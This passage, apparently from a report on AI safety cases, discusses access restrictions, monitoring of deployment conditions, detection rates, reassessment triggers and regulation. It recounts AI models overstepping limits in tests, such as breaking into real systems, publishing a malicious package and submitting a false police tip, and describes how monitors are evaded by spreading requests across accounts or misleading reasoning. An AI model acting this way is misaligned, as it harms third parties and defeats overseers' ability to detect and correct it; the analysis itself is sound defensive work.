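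Verification is also harder for some customers than for others. In Anthropic's offensive tier, a well-known testing firm may need only one accreditation. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or test report. Nationality and residence can also affect access. Life.ru reports that Russians with paid subscriptions who live permanently abroad were among those who lost their Claude accounts after passport checks.

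Critics also worry about who decides on access. If defenders come to depend on the best models, a few companies will control an important part of everyone's security. Several of Anthropic's launch partners are among the world's largest companies, and some of their smaller competitors had to wait. Governments also gain influence. The US government helped choose the first users of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic consults it on every application to its most permissive tier.

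Anthropic replies that limited access can protect people who don't have it. It chose Glasswing partners whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws by June. This is a good answer to the worry about security, as long as somebody fixes the flaws, but the worry about power remains because everyone else still depends on the choices of Anthropic and its partners.

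OpenAI wants to replace hand-picked lists with objective criteria and automated checks. In its April post, it said that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Published criteria leave less room for favouritism, but the easiest ones to automate concern identity, and someone paid to stand in for the real customer can meet them with a genuine passport. Judging a customer's purpose takes discretion, which critics of central control want to reduce. A developer therefore can't assume that its verification will stay as strict if it switches to objective criteria.

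A developer can also give everyone the model with stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable. That helps most users, but a penetration tester may need the functions that the safeguards block. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both objected to how the government intervened. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI said that government control of access should not become the long-term default. Both companies have a commercial interest in fewer delays, although clear rules would also help customers, who might otherwise suddenly lose access to a model.

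The case for restrictions weakens with time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Once attackers can get similar help elsewhere, restrictions prevent less harm and put the defenders they exclude at a greater disadvantage. The developer in the running example should therefore set a date to reconsider each restriction, and should also record how many genuine applicants it turns away.

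A developer could also let rejected applicants appeal, but a generous process helps impostors too. Anthropic allows rejected applicants to try again after seven days, which gives an honest firm a chance to find better evidence. If an impostor had a 10% chance of passing each time and the developer didn't link the applications, ten attempts would give the impostor about a 65% chance of passing at least once. The developer could reduce this risk by having a person compare each new application with earlier ones.

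Excluding too many people can also undermine the restriction. The Hacker News lists access restrictions, along with cost and privacy, among the reasons people turn to unofficial resellers. Some of those buyers may be defenders whom the developer should have approved, and their money helps fund services that attackers can also use.

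## What monitoring can show about a condition

A developer can enforce a condition without knowing whether it still holds. A customer may have lent out an account, or a contractor may have found another way in, as reportedly happened with Mythos Preview. The developer therefore has to monitor the condition, and a reviewer has to decide how strongly the absence of an alarm suggests that the condition holds.

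### Watching for harm and watching a condition

A developer can monitor for harm, such as an attack traced to its model, or monitor whether a deployment condition still holds. Monitoring the condition can give earlier warning because a condition often fails before anyone is hurt. For example, an untested tool might be available for days before a customer uses it in an attack.

Conditions also fail more often than their failures cause harm. If one failure in 50 leads to an attack, a developer that watches only for attacks will miss an average of 49 failures before the first attack, which may also go unnoticed.

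Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which provided the test environment, knew the connection was open until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

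Three real break-ins went unnoticed for up to three months, but checking the connection before each run could have revealed the fault before Claude attacked anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. The company now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

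The developer still has to watch for harm, because it can monitor only the conditions it has thought of. An attack that occurs while every listed condition seems to hold may reveal a condition that the safety case left out.

### What the developer can observe in the running example

| Condition | Directly observable | Observable only through a proxy | Not observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only verified organisations use the model | Which account sent a request, and from which network address | Whether an outsider is using the account, judging by unfamiliar networks, odd hours or a jump in usage | Who reads the answers after a customer passes them on |
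| 2. Customers cannot fine-tune the model or obtain its weights | Training jobs on the developer's servers; transfers over logged connections | Distillation, judging by large numbers of systematic questions | Theft by a route that nobody logs; what a thief does with a copy |
| 3. The model has only the tested tools | Tools that the service itself connects | Customers' own tools, judging by prompts that look like a scanner's output | What a customer does with code copied out by hand |
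| 4. Attackers are no better than the testers | Attempts that the safeguards block; methods that retests find | Attackers' progress, judging by outside reports and methods for sale on forums | A secret method that produces ordinary-looking conversations |

A proxy is a measurement that tends to change when the condition fails. It can also change when the condition still holds, and the person being monitored may be able to control it. For example, someone who buys access to a verified account can connect through a server in the customer's city and work office hours. Comparing tool lists is more dependable because customers can't edit the service's configuration.

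A model's written reasoning is also a proxy that the model can influence. In one of the hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code, and 15 real systems ran it. In September, Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of this incident. One type, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed it. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic itself had said in July that Claude believed it was in a simulation, but now thinks it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what Claude wrote.

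Better monitoring won't help with the failures in the last column. The developer has to prevent them, argue that they would do little damage, or accept them as residual risks.

### How much silence proves

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a condition has failed, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor is silent, either the condition holds or it has failed and the monitor has missed it. With a prior chance of failure *p* and a detection rate *d*, the chance of failure after silence is:

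P(failed, given silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose a condition holds in 90% of cases, and a monitor catches half of the failures and raises no false alarms. The monitor then misses a failure in 5% of all cases and is silent in 95%. When it is silent, the chance that the condition has failed is therefore 5/95, or about 5.3%.

| Share of failures the monitor catches | Chance of failure after silence |
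|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 0.55% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

The first row describes a monitor that measures the wrong thing, as NASA's 600 measurements a month did before the loss of Columbia. A reviewer cannot infer the detection rate from the number of measurements.

A detection rate can also fall without anyone noticing, as it did at Bhopal when operators switched off the refrigeration and raised the alarm's threshold. If a similar change cut a monitor's detection rate from 95% to 50%, the absence of an alarm would leave nearly ten times as much doubt about whether the condition held. The operators would also see fewer alarms and might conclude that the plant had become safer.

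Bhopal had warnings besides the alarm. As Leveson recounts, an audit two years earlier had found many safety devices, including alarms, inoperable or inadequate. A similar accident the year before had killed one person. Union Carbide did not make sure the faults were fixed, so better detection alone might not have prevented the disaster.

A long silence is more convincing than a short one if each check has an independent chance of catching the failure. With a 50% detection rate, two silent checks would reduce the 10% chance to 2.7%, and ten would reduce it to about 0.01%. But if the monitor always catches half the possible kinds of failure and never catches the other half, the chance falls to 5.3% after the first silent check and stays there however many follow. The monthly retests of the safeguards are probably closer to the second case, since testers who don't know a trick in March may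 well not know it in April.

A monitor may also raise no flags because it is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example from a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. For eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging, so the lack of flags from these platforms did not show good behaviour.

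An earlier Anthropic risk report, published in February while the gap was open, did not include these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". When it later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it said the discovery of the gap made other unknown gaps more likely.

Even a modest chance of such a gap matters. If a monitor catches 95% of failures when running, but has a 10% chance of not running, the chance of failure given silence is 1.6%, compared with 0.55% if the monitor were certain to be running. The developer can guard against this by sending a harmless test signal through the monitor every hour and checking that the alarm goes off. The test has to cover every route that real traffic takes. A signal sent only through Anthropic's customer service would not have revealed that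 the filters were off for contractors.

### Measuring the detection rate

The formula requires an estimate of the detection rate. The developer can get one by planting violations, which means deliberately breaking the condition without telling the people who run the monitor. In the running example, staff could log in to a consenting customer's account from an unfamiliar network, or connect a harmless untested tool to a dummy account, and then count how many of these violations the monitor caught.

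Showing that a monitor has a high detection rate takes many trials. If the monitor catches all of 20 planted violations, the developer can be 95% confident only that the detection rate is above 86%. At that rate, there would still be a 1.5% chance of failure when the monitor raised no alarm. To be equally confident that the rate is above 95%, the developer would need about 60 catches without a miss, as with the false applications for access.

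A red team can provide a harder test by trying to break the condition without getting caught. Its members can study the monitor and adapt when it catches them. The developer may want to give them some inside information, since a real attacker could get it from an employee.

Both methods can overstate the detection rate, because the people who design the tests often think of the same failures as the people who built the monitor. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of the kinds of failure that staff plant but only 20% of other kinds, and half of real failures are of other kinds. Its true detection rate is then 57.5%, and the chance of failure when the monitor raises no alarm is 4.5%, while the developer would have calculated 0.55%. Staff who suspect that a test is under way may also pay closer attention than usual.

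Real incidents make more realistic tests, but they are scarce. Anthropic checked several of its safeguards against the three hacking incidents it had studied in depth. The filters it supplies with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Even if these incidents were a random sample, catching three out of three would be consistent with a detection rate of only 37%. They probably aren't, because Anthropic could test its monitors only on incidents it had already found, and incidents that are hard for a monitor to detect may also be hard for investigators to find.

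The developer should measure the whole process, from the log to the person who acts on the alarm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that testing controls one at a time helps locate weaknesses, while testing them together can reveal problems between parts that each work in isolation. The two kinds of test are easy to confuse. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

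Suppose the logs capture 98% of violations, software flags 95% of those, and staff correctly confirm 80% of the flags. The overall detection rate is about 74%, so if no alarms are confirmed, a 2.8% chance of failure remains. Staff review may well be the weakest step. In its August post, Anthropic said that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use too long.

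### False alarms

False alarms only slightly weaken the evidence from a monitor's silence. If the monitor catches 95% of failures but also raises an alarm 20% of the time when the condition holds, silence lowers the chance of failure from 10% to 0.69%. But an alarm means a real failure only about 35% of the time.

The problem is worse when the developer monitors thousands of people. Suppose outsiders are using three of the 15,000 accounts in the earlier example. If the daily login review wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff will have about 150 false alarms to investigate each day and at most three real ones. They may start to dismiss alarms after a quick look. If the developer raises the alarm threshold to reduce their workload, it will probably miss more real cases. Either way, the detection rate falls, so the absence of confirmed alarms is weaker evidence that the condition holds.

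One solution is to run a broad search that takes little compute, then examine the results more carefully. In its September assessment, Anthropic described searching about 481 million transcripts for more incidents like those in the hacking tests. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which narrowed the search to 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed these. The search found the known incidents again and no others as serious.

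Even a careful second stage can't recover what the first stage missed. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The agent missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found the missing set in August while assembling records for an outside evaluator.

### Signals across accounts, privacy and other companies' platforms

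Some violations are hard to recognise in any single conversation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If the attacker splits 500 variations among 50 accounts, each account sends only ten. A limit of 100 per account would never trigger, but the same limit applied to all 50 accounts together would. To apply it that way, the developer must link the accounts, perhaps through their payment details, and keep the data long enough to compare them.

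Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, including on other companies' cloud platforms. An attacker who sends one suspicious request every four days can still escape a monitor that is triggered by ten, because at most eight requests will fall in any 30-day period.

Keeping data longer would help, but customers' conversations may contain legal advice, trade secrets or drug-safety reports. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of reviewers can read those that the software has flagged, and Anthropic records each time they do.

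Many companies in regulated industries still found the policy hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that the company planned to introduce from the autumn. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software checks it for patterns over time. The software sends any flags to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that OpenAI had announced a safety monitoring system that doesn't retain prompts or outputs.

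Sending flags to the customer makes sense if someone has stolen the customer's password, since the customer will want to stop the thief. It is much less useful if the customer is breaking the rules, because the customer would receive the evidence of its own violations. If the developer in the running example adopted a similar system, it would need another way to learn about dishonest customers. It might require customers to report serious flags, or it might count the flags itself without seeing the conversations behind them.

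Cloud platforms can also divide the evidence. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's platform, Amazon or Google holds the retained data. An attacker with accounts on several platforms might look like several minor users to anyone examining each platform separately.

The safety case should therefore state who monitors each platform and what they can see. If a quarter of violations occur on a platform that nobody monitors, the overall detection rate can't exceed 75%. Even if monitoring detects no violations, the chance of failure is then still at least 2.7%, however good the monitoring is on other platforms.

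### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Customer privacy is much less of an obstacle when a developer monitors its own tests. Yet on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and that Anthropic had taken months to discover some of them. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. For example, Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used it to run commands there.

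The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip from someone who supposedly remembered seeing a person "matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". As with the hacking tests, Anthropic could not have relied on the affected organisation to report the problem, because the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them.

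The report is useful here because Anthropic's assumptions about its tests failed in several ways:

- Nobody had stated the condition that mattered. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that it had told Haiku not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A monitor that checked only whether Haiku followed its instructions might have found nothing wrong with the police tip.
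- Anthropic had stated a condition but had not enforced it. In another evaluation, it told Haiku to stop before the final submission of a form. Haiku submitted the form several times, expecting another confirmation page.
- A condition failed during the test. An unreleased model was supposed to work on a practice copy of a government form. It submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. A check before the test might have found everything in order, so the developer would have needed to keep checking while the model worked.

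Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had previously done so only for cybersecurity and some other high-risk evaluations. The suspension will last until the company has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch this kind of behaviour. This is sensible because it makes working monitoring a requirement for access. Anthropic says its new measures blocked every reported case in tests, but these were again cases it had already found.

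Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The report covers internal activity at one company and doesn't establish how often deployment conditions fail. Other developers may have had similar incidents without finding or publishing them. But Anthropic wrote the instructions for these tests and had the transcripts. The developer in the running example will know less about what its customers are doing, so a reviewer should ask for recent measurements before accepting that a condition holds.

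False beliefs about test conditions can also undermine the test results. If a developer thinks a hacking test ran offline when the model could reach the internet, the score may reflect help the model found there. In the July incidents, the false condition also affected Claude's behaviour, because Anthropic had told the model it was true. Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model that it should not use the internet, rather than that it has no access.

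## What should set off a reassessment

When an indicator fires in the running example, the register specifies what the developer must do at once, such as disconnecting an untested tool within five minutes. That ends the immediate danger, but the safety case may still be wrong. If the tool got past the developer's controls, the developer needs to re-examine the claim that those controls work. A reassessment trigger is an event, measurement or date that obliges the developer to re-examine the safety case.

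### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | A monthly retest finds a method that yields serious help with an attack | Anything nobody measures, and any change that stays below the threshold |
| Event | A customer uses the model in an attack, or a researcher publishes a new jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) | Failures that nobody notices or traces to the model |
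| Planned change | The developer retrains the model, adds a tool or admits a new group of customers | Changes made by customers, attackers or suppliers, and changes that seem too small to declare |
| Date | The developer re-examines the whole safety case every six months | Failures that do their damage between reviews |

Planned changes are the easiest to deal with, because the developer can finish the reassessment before making them. But many changes are unplanned. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, lists changes in operation that can alter a system's abilities or risks. They include changes to software and tools, which a developer usually controls, and changes in human behaviour, which it doesn't.

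Small changes can also add up. Suppose the developer reassesses its safety case whenever an update raises the model's score on a hacking test by at least 10%. Ten updates of 3% each would raise the score by 34% without setting off a reassessment. The developer can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one that the safety case covered, instead of with the previous version.

A scheduled date is the only trigger that works when nobody has noticed anything. Suppose a condition has a 1% chance each month of failing in a way that none of the developer's monitors can detect. After a year without alarms, the chance that it has failed is 11%, and after two years it is 21%. If a review every six months found and repaired 80% of these failures, the chance would peak at about 7% just before each review, however long the service ran.

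This only works if the review uses methods that the monitors don't, such as visiting customers or hiring new testers. If staff just reread the monitors' logs, they will miss the same failures the monitors missed.

### What makes a trigger binding

Suppose an outside researcher reports a new jailbreak in the running example, and the developer blocks it within 24 hours, as the register requires. It still doesn't know whether its testers missed one trick or a whole family of them. Its safety case might deal with this situation in either of two ways:

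- "If we learn of a serious new jailbreak, we will review the safety case."
- "If our staff can reproduce a reported jailbreak, the head of safeguard testing reopens condition 4 that day. We admit no new customers during the review. All access is suspended after 14 days unless a reviewer outside the product team has approved the revised safety case. The reviewer may approve it only if five new testers have each spent a week looking for variants and found none."

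The two wordings differ mainly in what happens if the developer does nothing. Under the first, the model stays available indefinitely, so a slow review costs the developer nothing. Under the second, the developer loses revenue after two weeks, which gives it a strong reason to assign enough people to the review.

The second wording also names someone who must declare that the trigger has fired, and gives a simple test for deciding whether it has. Without these, staff could argue for weeks about whether a jailbreak was "serious". It would help to add that the trigger counts as fired if nobody rules on a report within, say, two days.

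A trigger should reopen only the claims it casts doubt on. If every report meant rewriting the whole safety case, staff would be reluctant to declare a trigger. A new jailbreak bears mostly on the condition about attackers, so the developer usually doesn't need to revisit its evidence about tools. But if someone has used the model in an attack and nobody knows how, the developer should treat all four conditions as open until it finds out which one failed.

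While condition 4 is open, the top-level claim is unsupported. If the developer keeps the service running for those 14 days, it accepts a residual risk, which a named person should approve in writing.

The developer should also decide in advance what evidence will allow it to return to normal. Otherwise it may be tempted to treat a few weeks without incident as proof that the problem has gone. Anthropic set such a condition in October for restoring live internet access to its internal evaluations.

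A hard deadline also has drawbacks. Suspending access hurts customers who use the model for defence, and a rushed reviewer may approve a poor safety case. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem under its first safety policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the end of a three-month interval. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Outsiders could learn that Anthropic was late only because the policy specified an interval, but the episode also shows how easily a company can move a deadline it set for itself.

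The developer in the running example could allow one extension, granted by someone who isn't responsible for sales. It should publish the reason and restrict access further in the meantime.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with their obligations under the AI Act. A developer that signs it must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, and explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. This justification serves much the same purpose as a safety case.

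The developer must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. That is very close to a list of defeaters. If one of the conditions occurs, the developer has grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification, and it must then update the report. The chapter gives other examples of such grounds:

- The model's abilities, its tendencies or the tools it can use have changed materially, or will do so.
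- People are using the model differently or building it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the original tests don't carry over to the real world, or that the risk assessment was materially wrong.

The last of these is the scope challenge, which the rules include as a reason to reopen the argument. Including similar models is also sensible, because a jailbreak that works on a competitor's model may well work on the developer's own.

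Deadlines depend on the trigger. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. In other cases, it should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, a deadline that is very open to interpretation.

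The six-month rule exempts a developer from sending an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, what it is able to do in its setting) have not changed since the last report. But in the running example, attackers could get much better at evading the safeguards while the model stayed the same. The developer would still have to update the report if it noticed this, but a date-based trigger is most useful when the developer hasn't noticed. The chapter also requires a yearly assessment without this exemption, but it covers the developer's general safety policy and may not reveal that the argument for a particular model has failed.

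The chapter covers the deployment in less detail while an update is under way. A developer may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it determines that they aren't, it must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, as necessary. But the rule on updating reports does not itself suspend access while the developer decides, so a developer could follow the code and still leave the model available throughout a long review.

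The chapter is more specific about who should be in charge. Developers can meet its requirements, for example, by giving the job of monitoring risk management to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products. That executive would be a good choice to declare that a trigger has fired.

### California and New York

The two American state laws require developers to publish their own rules for reassessment but mostly leave the content to them. The main duties in *California SB 53* (2025) apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including any criteria that trigger updates to it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

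These duties concern the company's general policy. For individual models, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and its framework must explain how it decides what counts as substantial. If the model stays the same but attackers improve, California law does not expressly require the developer to reopen the assessment it made at release.

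However, developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. So the state might be able to enforce the 14-day rule if the developer in the running example put it in its framework. If the developer wrote only that it "may review" the safety case, there would be almost nothing to enforce. This gives developers some reason to keep their triggers vague.

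New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions. Its amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a yearly review, publication of material changes within 30 days and a summary of risk assessments with each new or substantially modified model. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

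### Reporting an incident is a separate duty

A developer can report an incident to the authorities on time without reassessing its safety case to check whether the argument for deploying the model was wrong. The rules treat reporting and reassessment quite differently.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident | Duty to re-examine the argument for that model |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach; ten for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Yes, if the incident has materially undermined the justification; within a "reasonable" time |
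| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None stated, beyond what the developer's own framework requires |
| New York | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None stated, beyond what the developer's own framework requires |

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or, in New York, has good reason to believe that one has occurred, so they do nothing to speed up detection. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Even if these rules had covered the tip, no deadline would have started until that discovery.

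California and New York also define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a cyberattack counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight or evaded control. If a criminal in the running example bought a resold account and closely directed the model in an attack on a hospital, neither state would seem to require a report, because a human was supervising the model. Under the EU code, the developer would probably have to report the attack within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations.

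Conversely, some discoveries should reopen a safety case even when there is no incident to report. A tester who finds a reliable jailbreak has harmed nobody, but has shown that condition 4 is false. A developer that used the legal definition of an incident as its trigger would not reassess the case.

A developer should reopen its safety case when an incident comes to light, even if it doesn't yet fully understand what happened, and narrow the review once it knows the cause. The EU code requires a root cause analysis, but the initial report can leave it out, and the final report isn't due until 60 days after the incident has been resolved. If the developer waited until then to reopen the case, the same weakness might have remained for months.

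### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy sets firm dates for reporting but is much less firm about consequences. Since its rewrite in February 2026, the policy has committed the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. These reports assess the risk from all its deployed models. In May, Anthropic revised how it handles updates between reports when a particular model's risks change.

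Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, sets capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. For example, a model would cross one of them if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says it can't yet be highly specific about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The decision will therefore depend a good deal on judgement, at a time when the company has most to lose from finding that a model has crossed one.

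The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company does not commit unconditionally to following the recommendations if other developers don't, whereas its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That may be right, but the conditional commitment makes the policy less useful as a trigger, because a reader can predict fairly well when Anthropic will next examine its models but much less well what it will do if the results are bad.

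OpenAI relies mainly on two capability thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a system with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, such as further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also describes an "ongoing commitment" to reassess safeguards, but that phrase by itself is closer to a promise to review than to a deadline. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices align with California's law and the EU code.

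In August, OpenAI responded to two triggers at once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework.

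OpenAI did well to act on preliminary evidence instead of waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. It also stopped some of the work in the meantime, which goes further than promising a review. But the pause applied to training, so it is only indirect evidence of how the company would treat a model that customers already depend on.

Google DeepMind's framework also depends heavily on capability levels. Capability thresholds help decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards, but they are poorly suited to the conditions in the running example, because a customer can resell an account or an attacker can find a new jailbreak without any change in the model's score.

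### What the December 2025 assessment found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, compared twelve companies' published policies against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. It assessed what companies had written, so a company might do better or worse in practice.

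Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would have scored 54%. The low scores therefore partly reflect companies not adopting practices their peers already use, and not only the comparison of a young industry with nuclear power.

Two parts of the assessment concern risks that appear after deployment. One is risk identification, where the median score was 16%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find unknown risks, because their policies focused on listed categories such as biological weapons and hacking and did not define a process for detecting new threats. A company can't set a threshold for a risk it hasn't thought of, so without such a process it must rely on events and dates to trigger a reassessment.

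The other is risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring and had a median of 21%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that developers should keep checking whether safeguards work, because attackers' methods can improve while the model stays the same. The EU's exception to its six-month rule doesn't account for this possibility.

SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that without change logs, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a revision was sensible or just weakened a commitment. New rules help with this. California requires developers to publicly justify material changes, and the EU code requires a change log, though developers send it to the AI Office and need not publish it in full.

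Anthropic's later revisions added scheduled Risk Reports, which are an improvement because they require the company to reassess models it has already released. But SaferAI's complaint about discretion still applies. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and Anthropic has since made more of its policy conditional on what other companies do. None of the Anthropic or OpenAI revisions described above automatically suspends a deployed model when a review is late.

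### The criticism that safety cases stop at release

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at the University of York, argues that much of the literature on safety cases for frontier AI concentrates on the decision to deploy. The researchers point out that an influential framework by Clymer and colleagues (2024) applies a safety case to a particular "deployment window". In older industries, a safety case covers a system from early development until it is taken out of service.

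They give an example of how this can mislead people. Bowen and colleagues read a British defence standard as requiring only one compelling safety case, after which testing could stop. The York researchers reply that the armed forces keep re-evaluating equipment until they retire it. Safety engineers have long used the term "shelf-ware" for a safety case that nobody opens again after approval.

The criticism is fair about what the existing work emphasises, but that work already contains a partial reply. The York researchers acknowledge that AI safety cases sometimes include continuous monitoring after deployment, and that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. But monitoring alone does not oblige a developer to reopen the safety case.

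Binding triggers would address much of the complaint about what happens after release, but not the York researchers' other objection, that aircraft are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design and not merely because they passed their final tests. If the developer in the running example finds a family of jailbreaks, another filter may block the known ones, but the cause may lie in how the developer trained the model. The reassessment should be able to reopen training decisions too, even if the only remedy is to withdraw the model and train a new one.

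## Responding before harm occurs

A monitored defeater prevents harm only if the developer can restrict the model soon enough after a condition fails. Detecting the failure, deciding what to do and acting must together take less time than the failure needs to create an unacceptable risk:

detection time + decision time + action time < time from failure to unacceptable risk

Industrial engineers call the right-hand side the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The response should be fast enough even under worst-case conditions.

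Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, discusses a common rule of thumb that a sensor, a controller and a valve should together take less than half the available time to shut down a process, because valves stick and sensors slow down with age. He calculates that this margin lets the response slow by about 7% a year for ten years. He finds the rule somewhat arbitrary and would base the margin on how fast the particular equipment is likely to deteriorate. An AI developer's response can deteriorate too, for example when experienced staff leave, so the developer should time it regularly.

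Dearden counts response time from when the measurement crosses its threshold, because the time of the original failure may be unknown. For a deployed AI model, this would leave out the time taken to detect the failure, which is often the longest stage. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security risks in critical infrastructure, uses a better measure for this purpose, the time from the onset of unsafe behaviour to effective containment.

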